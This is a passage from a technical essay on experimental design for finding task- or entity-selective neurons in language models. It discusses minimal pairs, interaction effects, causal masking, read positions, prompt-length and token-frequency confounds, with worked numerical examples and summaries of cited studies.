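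The search might also find few such neurons, because attention could perform much of the operation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports patching results that suggest models calculate answers about months and weekdays in MLPs rather than attention. But *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies sums in which the solved examples are all one too high, so the model must infer that it should add one, and traces this inference to attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, the heads it associates with the inferred function are in layers 23 and 26.

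## Prompts that differ in one word

Most operations have to be named in the prompt, unlike the gap between two months, which can be left implicit. Researchers can still keep the rest of the prompt the same. "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" share a country, a sentence structure and a general topic. They also have the same length if the model encodes "capital" and "currency" as one token each. None of these shared features can directly cause a difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts.

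Changing the word changes more than the operation. "Capital" can also mean money or an upper-case letter, and one of the two words is more common than the other. The answer also changes, from a city to a currency, just as swapping a plus sign for a minus sign almost always changes the result.

A single pair also can't show whether the same word change would have the same effect for Japan, and for neuron R in the first example it would not.

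### Sentences and strings of non-words

Many searches for specialised units start from a much looser contrast. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed one from brain imaging, where researchers locate language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to a control condition. They ran language models on 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. For each unit they calculated Welch's t-statistic, the difference between the two average activations divided by its standard error. They called the units with the highest values the model's "language network". A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer, not an MLP neuron, and LLaMA-3-8B has 131,072 such units.

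When the researchers ablated the top 1% of units in five models and prompted them with "The quick brown fox", all five produced gibberish. When they ablated the same number of random units instead, four of the five still finished the familiar sentence.

It is less clear what the units respond to. Besides being language, the sentences have familiar words, grammatical structure, a meaning and a fairly predictable continuation, and the strings of non-words have none of these. A unit that responds to any familiar word would get the same label as one that responds to grammar. The researchers' follow-up, with new stimuli, separates two of these properties:

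| | Real words | Non-words |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence structure** | ordinary sentences | sentences with non-words such as "blay" as content words |
| **No structure** | scrambled sentences | scrambled non-words |

The original contrast compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. These cells lie on a diagonal, like the capital of France and the currency of Japan, so their difference adds the two main effects and cancels the interaction. With all four cells, AlKhamissi and colleagues found a pattern similar to that in human language areas, which respond most to ordinary sentences, less to the two intermediate conditions and least to scrambled non-words. Both properties therefore seem to contribute. But the result is an average over the selected units, and a mixture of units that respond only to words and units that respond only to structure could produce the same average as units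 that respond to both.

Similar contrasts for reasoning and for social understanding were less successful. Ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random ones in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding.

### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, used a tighter contrast from BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences in 67 grammatical categories. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error. The researchers trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages, and recorded each unit's absolute activation at the last token of each sentence. They then kept the top 5% of units by t-statistic, separately for the MLP and for each part of attention.

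The sentences come in pairs, but the t-test treated them as two independent groups. This gives up much of what pairing offers, as an imaginary neuron and three pairs can show:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Unacceptable | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

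The neuron is more active on the acceptable sentence every time, by almost the same amount. An unpaired test compares the difference of 1.0 with the large variation between sentences and gives t = 0.4. A paired test uses only the last row and gives t = 17. With a thousand pairs in each category, the unpaired test can still detect such a neuron but ranks it below neurons whose activation depends less on the rest of the sentence. Taking absolute values could also hide an effect, especially in gated models, where a neuron might switch from +3 to −3.

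The phrases "these boys" and "these boy" differ in noun number as well as acceptability, so a neuron that just responds to plural nouns would respond more strongly to the acceptable phrase. Adding the pair "this boy" and "this boys" separates the two properties, because the acceptable phrase in that pair has the singular noun.

Which units get labeled as grammar units also depends on the context that the two sentences in a pair share. Issam and colleagues repeated the search with a translation of the acceptable sentence placed before both members of each pair. Without the translation, the grammar units were most numerous in layers 5 to 7. With it, they were mostly in layers 10 and 11, near the end of the network. The sentences within each pair still differed in the same way, so the change came from adding the translation.

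Keeping the top 5% always produces a list, so the researchers ran the same selection on untrained models with the same starting weights and used the overlap between those lists as a baseline. After this correction, models whose first languages had similar grammar shared somewhat more English grammar units, provided that English training had started late. The correlations with grammatical distance were modest, from about −0.23 to −0.37. This control is useful for any top-k ranking because it measures how much two lists overlap before a model has learned anything.

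### Matched pairs for 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied matched contrasts to MLP neurons on a much larger scale. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different correct answers. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the researchers gave each neuron the score

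score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with the neuron's activation. This approximates the effect of patching each neuron without a separate run for every one. They read the neurons at the last token of the prompt, added up the scores over all pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1%, or about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model.

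Two such lists had an average overlap of 12.9% if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on at least one of the lists, so two lists shared about 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but most neurons on a list are specific to its task even within a domain.

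The researchers then ran the model on one task while replacing the activations of another task's neurons with values from the altered prompt of the task being run. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The separation was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and about 2 points and the difference was not statistically significant. The separation also applies mainly to the highest-ranked neurons. When the lists contained the top 5%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

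What these neurons are selective for depends on what the pairs change, and this varies between tasks:

| Task | Original | Altered | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 132 − 129 | 130 − 129 | an operand |
| Sorting numbers | ascending order | descending order | the operation |
| Stacking objects | which is easier to stack | which is harder to stack | the question |
| Emotions | Ali won the competition | Ali lost the competition | the event |
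| Reflection of light | a flashlight on charcoal | a flashlight on a steel knife | the whole scenario |

A neuron that is equally active on every subtraction has the same activation on 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, so its score for the subtraction task is zero. Most of the arithmetic tasks change an operand in this way, so their lists of top neurons leave out pure operation neurons. The neurons they include are more likely to carry an operand, an intermediate result or the answer. But in the sorting task, a neuron for ascending order could score highly. Grouping the tasks by what changes within their pairs, as well as by domain, would show whether this affects the overlaps.

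Subtracting activations also helps by removing neurons that respond to a topic in general, such as physical objects, because both prompts have the same topic. Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the result. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity, although the effect was smallest with the control that best captures sentence meaning. They also found hardly any separation between the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2 Small, which can't do most of those tasks.

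Shared kinds of answers remain a possible explanation. For example, the answers to arithmetic tasks are numbers, so neurons that promote particular numbers could appear on several of the lists. The similarity controls don't rule this out because they compare only the prompts. GPT-2 is also a weak control because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts on the reasoning tasks, so the activity of neurons that promote answers would have differed little between them.

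### When the effect of a word reverses

Even when two prompts differ in only one word, the effect of that word can depend on the other words. The clearest evidence comes from *Shared relations, specific choices*, a preprint by Kaixiang Shu, though it concerns attention outputs, which are whole vectors, rather than single neurons. Each prompt gives a property for each of two people, followed by a question about one of them. For example, if Lina is red and Niko is blue, the correct answer to a question about Lina is "red".

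In the first experiment, Shu varied both colours and always asked about the same person, which gives four prompts of 16 tokens. The measurements are from the token of the name in the question. A comparison task varied the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and of a second noun that the model might mistake for the subject. The results for the middle layer of each model were as follows:

| Model | Interaction share, colours | Cosines, colours | Interaction share, grammar | Cosines, grammar |
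|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 48.9% | −0.38, −0.26 | 0.7% | 0.98, 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | −0.82, −0.81 | 5.8% | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | −0.60, −0.60 | 9.4% | 0.70, 0.59 |

Each of the two words that vary has its own cosine, which compares how changing that word moves the vector in two contexts that differ only in the other word. A cosine of 1 means that the change moves the vector in the same direction in both contexts, and −1 means that the directions are opposite. In the grammar task, changing a noun from singular to plural had much the same effect in both contexts. For colours, the effect was partly or largely reversed.

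The reversal follows from the size of the interaction. Let a be +1 if Lina is red and −1 if she is blue, and let b be the same for Niko. The vector is then

h = m + a·A + b·B + ab·I

where A and B are the main effects and I is the interaction. Changing Lina from blue to red adds 2(A + I) if Niko is red and 2(A − I) if Niko is blue. The product of these two vectors is 4(|A|² − |I|²), which is negative whenever I is longer than A. For a single neuron, A and I are just numbers, and the effect changes sign under the same condition.

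If A and B are equally long and perpendicular to I, the cosine follows from the interaction share s:

cosine = (1 − 3s) / (1 + s)

For the three models, this formula gives −0.31, −0.81 and −0.58, close to the measured values. The cosines therefore add little evidence beyond the interaction shares. The formula also shows that the reversal starts when the interaction exceeds a third of the variance. Neuron R is exactly at this threshold, since changing the operation has no effect on it for Japan.

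The term ab is +1 if the two people have the same colour and −1 if they don't, so the interaction distinguishes "same" from "different". Changing Lina from blue to red makes the colours match if Niko is red and differ if Niko is blue.

When two colours match, the same word appears twice, which could explain much of the interaction. Shu tested this with prompts that begin "In this code, crimson and cherry mean red; navy and denim mean blue," so that two people can belong to the same category without a repeated word. The interaction share was 48% in Qwen and 56% in Llama with a repeated word, but 6% and 8% with different words for the same category. Most of the interaction in these two models depended on the word occurring twice, though some information about matching categories probably remained.

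A minimal pair keeps the surrounding words the same but can change how the new word relates to them. This could affect factual prompts that begin with solved examples, like those of Deng and colleagues. If the examples all contain "capital city" and only the final question changes to "currency", that question no longer repeats the examples' wording, so a neuron that responds to repetition would look like one that responds to questions about capitals.

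The sign of an intervention's effect can apparently also depend on the prompts and answer words. Shu took the average direction of the interaction from one set of prompts, then added it when the two people's categories matched and subtracted it when they differed. In ordinary colour prompts, this increased Qwen's preference for the colour of the person in the question over the other person's. In the code prompts, the same vector at the same strength decreased the corresponding preference. The difference between the answers' scores changed by only two or three thousandths of a unit, and Llama showed no reversal.

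### The difference of differences

To find out whether an effect holds in another context, the experimenter needs a second pair with the same change. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| | Niko is red | Niko is blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Lina is red** | 5 | 2 |
| **Lina is blue** | 1 | 4 |

With Niko red, changing Lina from blue to red raises the activation by 5 − 1 = 4, so the neuron appears to prefer a red Lina. With Niko blue, the same change gives 2 − 4 = −2, and the neuron appears to prefer a blue one. Averaging the two effects gives 1, which is twice the main effect A. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference of differences:

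D = (5 − 1) − (2 − 4) = 6

In the notation above, the two effects are 2(A + I) and 2(A − I), so D = 4I. Here A = 0.5, B = 0 and I = 1.5. The interaction accounts for 1.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 90% of the variance, so the neuron mainly responds to whether the two colours match.

The subtraction also removes whatever the changed word contributes by itself. If the word "red" after Lina's name always adds 2 to the activation, because of its meaning or its frequency, both effects contain this 2 and it cancels in D. The same calculation separates agreement from plural nouns:

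D = [a(these boys) − a(these boy)] − [a(this boys) − a(this boy)]

If a neuron's activation is 3 for plural nouns and 1 for singular ones, the difference of differences is 2 − 2 = 0. If its activation is 3 for correct agreement and 1 for errors, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4.

The expected D depends on the claim. An agreement neuron should have a large D because agreement is itself an interaction between two words. An operation neuron should have a large average difference between "capital" and "currency", and a D close to zero when the experimenter compares France with Japan. A neuron with a small D may still be responding to the word "capital" rather than the operation, so the experimenter still has to test the operation with a second wording.

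Each D combines the noise of four activations instead of two. If the errors are independent, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single difference, so testing for an interaction takes more prompts.

### Changing who and what the question is about

In the four colour prompts, the question is always about the same person. A neuron that is active whenever the correct answer is "red" would therefore look like a neuron for that person's colour. Shu also used a design that crosses the two colours with the name in the question, giving eight prompts of 15 tokens, such as "In the story, Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears".

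Let r be +1 if the question is about Lina and −1 if it is about Niko. A neuron with an activation of 1 when the answer is red and 0 otherwise then has the activation

½ + ¼(a + b + ar − br)

Its variance divides equally among four terms: Lina's colour, Niko's colour, and the interaction of each colour with the name in the question. No single pair of prompts would reveal this pattern.

In the attention outputs, by contrast, the name in the question accounted for 99% of the variance in GPT-2, 54% in Qwen and 80% in Llama, measured at that name's token in the middle layer. This is unsurprising, because changing the question changes the token being measured. The interaction between the two colours was mostly the same whichever person the question was about. A single direction, fitted on one set of names, captured 80% to 89% of this interaction for names outside that set.

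At the last token in a late layer, each person's colour accounted for 31% to 39% of the variance in the attention output, while the interaction between that colour and the name in the question accounted for less than 5%. The output therefore contained both colours but only a small signal for choosing between them. These figures cover only one layer's contribution, so other layers may have contributed more of that signal.

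The largest design also varies the property in the question, so it crosses operation with entity. Each of two people has a colour and a shape, and the question can be about either property of either person. Four binary properties and two binary choices of question give 2⁶ = 64 prompts. The two colours interacted about as strongly when the question was about shape as when it was about colour, and the same was true of the two shapes. In Qwen, for example, the share was 59% in both cases. A colour and a shape hardly interacted, with shares of about 1% or less. This would fit a response to repeated words, since "red" can be both people's colour but can't be a shape.

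Shu used these prompts to study interactions between properties, but they would also suit a search for neurons that track the operation. A neuron that responds to colour questions would have all its variance in the main effect of the property in the question. A neuron for the answer "red" could resemble it, because only colour questions have that answer, and would have a third of its variance in the same main effect.

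One version of the experiment avoids this by using the same two code words as answers for both colours and shapes. For example, one code word might stand for red and square, and the other for blue and circle. Each code word is then the right answer to half the colour questions and half the shape questions. A neuron selective for one of the code words would show no main effect of the property in the question, while a neuron selective for colour questions would still show its full effect.

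## Word order, prompt length and the token where the neuron is read

A neuron has an activation at every token of a prompt, so the experimenter has to choose which one to use. The activation at a token can't depend on later words, so the same neuron can look selective for the operation or the entity depending on the word order and which token the experimenter reads.

### The causal mask

Most of the models in these experiments have a causal mask in their attention layers, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Shared relations, specific choices* expresses this mathematically by stating that the derivative of the state at one position with respect to the input at any later position is zero.

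The prompts "France has as its capital" and "France has as its currency" are identical up to and including "France", so every neuron in every layer has the same activation at that token in both. The activation a(o, e) there depends only on e, so the operation effect and the interaction are exactly zero, even for a neuron that responds strongly to requests for capitals. In "The capital of France", the operation comes first, so the activation at "France" can reflect both factors. At "capital", the entity effect must be zero.

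In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the state at the start token that Llama and Mistral models automatically add before the text. Across eight prompts that differed after this token, the standard deviation of the state was zero in every layer they checked. Experimenters can test their code by checking for such zeros. In the entity-first prompts, an operation effect at "France" beyond rounding error would mean that something is wrong, for example that the code reads the wrong token.

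To see how order changes a label, suppose a neuron's activation is 1, plus 2 once the text has mentioned a capital, plus 1 once it has mentioned France:

| Order | Read at | capital, France | capital, Japan | currency, France | currency, Japan | Operation share | Entity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation first | country | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Entity first | country | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
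| Operation first | operation word | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Entity first | operation word | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

An experimenter who reads this neuron at the country token would call it mainly an operation neuron if the prompts used one word order and a pure entity neuron if they used the other.

If Yona and colleagues had put the name before the question in their templates, each neuron's activation at a given name would have been the same for every question, and their stability score would have ranked neurons by strength alone.

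The argument doesn't apply to BERT, where Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons, because each token in BERT also receives information from later tokens.

### Using both word orders

A balanced design includes every pairing of operation and entity in both orders. Two operations and two entities then give eight prompts, such as:

- "Topic: the capital of France. Answer:"
- "Topic: France and its capital. Answer:"

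The experimenter reads the neuron at the prompt's final colon, where both the operation and the entity can affect its activation, and treats word order as a third factor. An operation neuron should show an effect of operation within each word order.

The shared ending matters because the prompts would otherwise end with the operation in "France has as its capital" and with the entity in "The capital of France". A neuron that responds only to the current word would then appear selective for the operation in the first order and for the entity in the second.

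The prompts share an opening for two reasons. First, many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat the space before a word as part of the token, so "France" at the beginning of a text can be a different token from "France" in the middle of a sentence. Second, the first token can affect everything after it. Qwen2.5 models don't add a start token, so the prompt's first word takes that position. In Qwen2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found two attention heads whose output at a much later token depended largely on which token came first. The first token's identity explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of one head's output and 86% for the other. If half the prompts began with "The" and half with a country, this signal would differ between the two halves.

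Averaging the two orders at the country token would be a mistake because it would understate the operation effect, which is zero by construction in half the prompts. For the neuron in the table, the averaged activations would be 3, 2, 2 and 1, giving operation and entity equal shares.

Using both orders doubles the number of prompts, and the model may not handle both equally well. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that models answered multiple-choice questions over 14 percentage points more accurately when the background passage came before the question and options than when it came last. It attributes the difference to the causal mask, which prevents the options from receiving information from a passage that comes after them. Moving a country's name within a short phrase is a much smaller change, but comparing the model's accuracy in the two orders is still worthwhile.

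### Three places to read a neuron

The main studies of neurons chose different read positions:

| Read position | Used by | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the entity | Yona and colleagues | responses to the name, which is the current token |
| Last token of the prompt | Nikankin and colleagues, Naganna and colleagues, Han and colleagues | responses to the answer, which the model is about to predict |
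| Average over all tokens | Liu and colleagues | responses that last for many tokens, and short prompts |

Naganna and colleagues based their choice of token on an experiment in which they trained linear probes to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the residual stream at every layer and token. In Llama 3 8B, the probes first predicted the answer reliably at the final token, whether the problem was in symbols, code or words. This is a good reason to look there for neurons that help produce the answer. But a probe trained to predict the operator might have succeeded at an earlier token, so the final token isn't necessarily the best place to look for operation neurons.

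The read position also complicates comparisons between studies. Yona and colleagues' entity neurons were mostly in early layers, while the relation units of Liu and colleagues were mostly in the middle layers. This could reflect a real difference between entities and operations, or it could be due to the methods, since one study read neurons at the name, the other averaged over the prompt, and they used different models. Recording both kinds of neuron at every token of the same prompts could help separate these explanations. This takes little extra computation because the model already calculates all the activations, but it produces many more comparisons and therefore more chance findings.

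### How averaging penalises long prompts

If a neuron has an activation of 5 at one token and 0 at all the others, its average activation is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in a six-token prompt and 5/10 = 0.50 in a ten-token prompt. A longer template therefore lowers the average even though the neuron's response is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' templates differ in length. The prompts about fathers add only "'s father is named?" to the person's name, while those about headquarters have the form "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of?" Every prompt then ends with "Answer:".

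Averaging activations over prompts of different lengths could produce false relation neurons as well as hide real ones. For example, every English prompt contains a question mark. A unit with an activation of 5 there and 0 elsewhere would have its highest averages on the shortest prompts, so the average-precision ranking could place it near the top for the relation with those prompts. A unit with an activation of −5 there would average −0.83 on the shorter prompts and −0.50 on the longer ones, so it would rank highly for the relation with the longest prompts. Names also vary in length, which would blur the pattern but not remove it. Liu and colleagues don't report how much length contributed to their rankings.

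The start token can have a similar effect. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, excluded it from part of their analysis because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Liu and colleagues excluded padding tokens, which only make the prompts in a batch equally long. If their average still included the start token, a unit with an activation of 30 there and 0 elsewhere would average 5 over six tokens and 3 over ten. Its average would vary with the prompt's length even though the unit responds to nothing in the prompt.

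Equal length alone doesn't solve the problem, because the average also depends on where the operation word is. If a neuron's activation is 0 before the operation word and 5 from that word to the end of an eight-token prompt, the average is 35/8 ≈ 4.4 when the operation word is the second token and 15/8 ≈ 1.9 when it is the sixth. In "Ronald Reagan's father is named?", the name comes before the operation word, so its tokens can't show an operation effect, but they still count towards the average.

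Other ways of combining activations across tokens have different biases. Extra tokens don't dilute the maximum or the sum, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high maximum, and a sum adds up background activity. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 at every token would have a sum of 1.2 over six tokens and 2.0 over ten.

Liu and colleagues set the selected units to zero throughout the prompt, so their ablation results don't depend on the averaging in the same way. The translations changed the word order for some relations. The English father prompts begin with the name, while the German, Spanish and French ones begin with "Der Vater von", "El padre de" and "Le père de". The drop in accuracy after ablation suggests that many of the units matter in both orders, but it can't show which token they respond at.

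### Neurons that respond to position

Prompt length also matters when the experimenter reads the neuron only at the last token, because that token's position changes with the length of the prompt and some neurons respond to position itself.

Voita and colleagues found such neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and recorded whether each MLP neuron was active, meaning above zero. Let f(t) be the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position t, and f its overall frequency. They measured how much position reveals about the neuron's activity by its mutual information,

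I = average over t of [ f(t) log( f(t)/f ) + (1 − f(t)) log( (1 − f(t))/(1 − f) ) ]

The mutual information I between a neuron's activity and token position is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position. A neuron counted as positional if I exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active 70% of the time in the first half of a text and 30% in the second half scores 0.08 and passes. With frequencies of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 and fails.

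In the smaller models, many positional neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, almost regardless of the text. Ten of these in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model together covered all positions. The largest models had no such neurons, and their positional neurons followed broader patterns, such as never being active beyond a certain position.

The threshold is less suitable for short prompts. Voita and colleagues began this search after noticing neurons that were active only at the first few tokens. A neuron that is always active at the first five of 2,048 positions and never afterwards scores about 0.02, which is below the threshold, yet it would distinguish a five-token prompt from a six-token one. An experimenter with short prompts should calculate the mutual information over only the positions those prompts occupy.

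OPT gives every position its own vector, which makes position easy to learn. But Voita and colleagues also trained a small model without position encoding, and it still developed strong positional neurons, though none that switched on and off at regular intervals. The causal mask can explain how. It limits attention to the current and earlier tokens, and the attention weights over those tokens add up to 1. If a head weights them all equally, the first token gets a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/10 at the tenth, so the head's output can indicate the position.

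Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. Ruscio and colleagues nevertheless found effects of absolute position in all three families, mostly near the beginning of a text. For Llama-3.2-3B, they measured how much more of the variance in attention scores they could explain by adding absolute position to distance:

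| Token positions | Additional variance explained |
|---|---|
| First 5 | 30% |
| Next 7 | 8% |
| Next 13 | 3% |
| After the first 25 | less than 2% |

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) examined encoders, which have no causal mask. With rotary encoding, probes explained at most 32% of the variance in absolute position in any layer, compared with at least 97% in the first three layers of a version with absolute position vectors. This is consistent with the causal mask being a major source of position information in left-to-right models.

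These results concern attention scores and whole hidden states, so they don't show how many neurons in current models respond to position. But factual prompts are often shorter than 25 tokens, so the difference between a six-token prompt and a ten-token prompt falls in the range where position seems to matter most.

### Ways to control for length

The most direct solution is to give all prompts the same number of tokens, as in the month prompts and in *Shared relations, specific choices*. This rules out total length as an explanation and allows comparison at the same position in every prompt. However, it excludes many entities and wordings. For example, most people's names can't be used if every name must be a single token. Some positions must still differ if the design uses both word orders. The country comes last in "the capital of France" but first in "France and its capital".

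Researchers can also count tokens from the end of the prompt. Naganna and colleagues did this when they calculated average activations for ablation, because their symbolic, code and word problems had different lengths. This aligns the final tokens without discarding any prompts. But the final tokens still have different absolute positions, and tokens further back may play different roles. For example, the token five places before the end may be a number in one prompt and the word "apples" in another.

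The experimenter can also put varying amounts of neutral text before each prompt. With additions of 0, 4 and 8 tokens, a six-token prompt ends at position 6, 10 or 14, and a ten-token prompt at 10, 14 or 18, so the two can be compared at positions 10 and 14. This triples the number of prompts. The added text may itself affect the neuron, so every operation needs the same additions. They must be real text because the model is normally set to ignore padding tokens. A simpler version puts the same 25 or so tokens before every prompt. The prompts still end at different positions, but later in the sequence, where position appears to matter less.

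Finally, one can include length as a covariate, which means estimating its effect along with those of the operation and entity. This works only if length also varies within each operation. Suppose each operation has two wordings, and two neurons have these average activations:

| Prompt | Tokens | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, short wording | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Capital, long wording | 8 | 2 | 3 |
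| Currency, short wording | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Currency, long wording | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1's activation falls by 0.5 with each additional token and doesn't differ between operations at the same length. Neuron 2's activation depends on the operation and not on length. With only the first and last rows, both neurons would have activations of 3 and 1, and no statistical correction could distinguish the two neurons.

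Using prompt length as a covariate discards no prompts, but a linear correction can fail if a neuron is active only within a certain range of positions. Ruscio and colleagues faced a similar problem with the distance between tokens. They estimated a separate value for each distance because a linear term would have wrongly attributed some of the effect of distance to absolute position. Doing the same for prompt length requires several prompts of each length for every operation.

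### Names that consist of several tokens

Prompts with the same number of words can differ in token length, because tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones. "Paris" and "Vajiralongkorn", the name of the king of Thailand, are both single words, but the second is likely to need several tokens. The token count of a number also depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3 encodes 7 and 226 as one token each, whereas a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits would use one token for 7 and three for 226. The experimenter therefore has to count tokens separately for each model.

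The causal mask also applies within a name. At "New", every neuron has the same activation in "The location of New York" and "The location of New Mexico", so the entity has no effect. This is why Yona and colleagues read the last token of the name. However, one name can be the beginning of another, and their list includes both New York and New York City, with different top neurons. The prompts about these two are identical up to "York", so the neuron for New York must respond equally in both at that token. There, it can be selective only for names that begin with "New York".

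The last token may also be only a small part of the name, such as "Union" in "European Union". Averaging over the name's tokens would include the rest but bring back dilution. A response of 5 at one token and 0 at any others would average 5 for a one-token name and 1.25 for a four-token name. One could instead read the neuron at a word that follows every name, such as "is", so that the current token is always the same. But information about the name has to reach that word through attention, which may happen only after the early layers where Yona and colleagues found most of their entity neurons.

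## Token frequency and the filtering of wrong answers

Names that take several tokens are mostly rare, so giving every prompt the same number of tokens also partly matches the prompts for word frequency. But even among single-token words, some can be a hundred times more common than others in a model's training text. Frequency affects both neurons' activations and which questions the model answers correctly. Many experimenters discard the questions it gets wrong, which can unbalance the design.

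### Frequency on both axes of the table

France appears far more often in text than Bhutan, so a neuron that responds to common words would respond more to France. In a crossed design, this can produce an entity effect but not an operation effect, because every operation has the same countries. Differences in frequency between operation words can produce an operation effect. In a nested design, the operation effect also includes any difference in frequency between the groups of entities, for example if the people in the questions about mothers are more famous than the athletes in the questions about playing positions.

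Including several entities of about the same frequency helps because a neuron for France should not respond as strongly to Germany or Japan as to France. For operations, the experimenter can word each one in a common and a rare way. For example, "job" is more common than "spouse", but "wife" is more common than "occupation". A neuron that prefers common words would respond more to "job" than to "spouse" and more to "wife" than to "occupation", whereas a neuron for questions about work would respond more to "job" and "occupation".

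Some neurons act on frequency directly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, described "token frequency neurons" in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. These neurons raise or lower the score of every possible next token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. To find them, the researchers defined a frequency direction with one value for each token t,

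v(t) = log p(t) − mean of log p

where p(t) is the token's share of the training text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. Then they measured the change again after restoring the original component of the scores along v. If the change was now much smaller, the neuron had worked largely through frequency.

One such neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions towards the overall frequencies of tokens and makes the model less confident. It does this by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

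These findings concern a neuron's effect on the output, so they don't show that it responds to the frequency of words in the prompt. Such a neuron could still complicate a search for selective neurons. Suppose it is most active when the model's predictions are uncertain, and those predictions are less certain for Bhutan than for France and less certain for currencies than for capitals. The neuron would show both an entity effect and an operation effect without responding to any particular country or question.

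### Frequency bands in a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied the frequency of the entities while keeping the operation, copying, fixed. Each prompt contained six words, ten other words, and then the first five of those six again, and the model had to predict the sixth. All the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band.

They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The training text of these models is public, so the researchers could count every token in it, about 300 billion in all. They took words that are single tokens, set aside the rarest and commonest 1%, and divided the rest into five bands. Within each band, the upper limit is about 3.5 times the lower one:

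| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Words | Words used after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.4–1.3 | 935 | none |
| Low | 1.3–4.5 | 14,768 | 703 |
| Medium | 4.5–15 | 6,917 | 703 |
| High | 15–54 | 2,884 | 703 |
| Very high | 54–186 | 821 | 703 |

Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, so the researchers used only lowercase words and took the same number of words of each character length from every band. The number of letters in a single-token word isn't part of the model's input, but length may correlate with other properties that matter. The very low band had only 97 lowercase words, most of them long. Matching the other bands to these would have left far fewer than 703 words in each, so the researchers excluded the band from the main comparison. Even without it, the low band lost about 95% of its words.

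For each band and for a mixed condition, they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to perform the task. The search goes through the connections one at a time and removes those the model can lose with little change in its predictions. The resulting circuit is made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not individual neurons.

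The circuits differed between bands. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. In the largest model, low-band circuits contained 3.2% of all connections and very-high-band circuits contained 2.5%.

These differences were largely unrelated to what the circuits could do. When the researchers added the connections unique to one band's circuit to those common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. Most of these unique connections did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

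A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for the original band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zero. But zeroing left the three largest models barely able to do the task. When they replaced activations with means instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The results therefore don't rule out modest specialisation.

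The researchers also replaced the model's whole state at the last token with the state from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then nearly always gave the other prompt's answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in three of the five models the reported figures come from the last layer. After that layer, the model only converts the state into a prediction, so it must give the other prompt's answer whenever it answers that prompt correctly.

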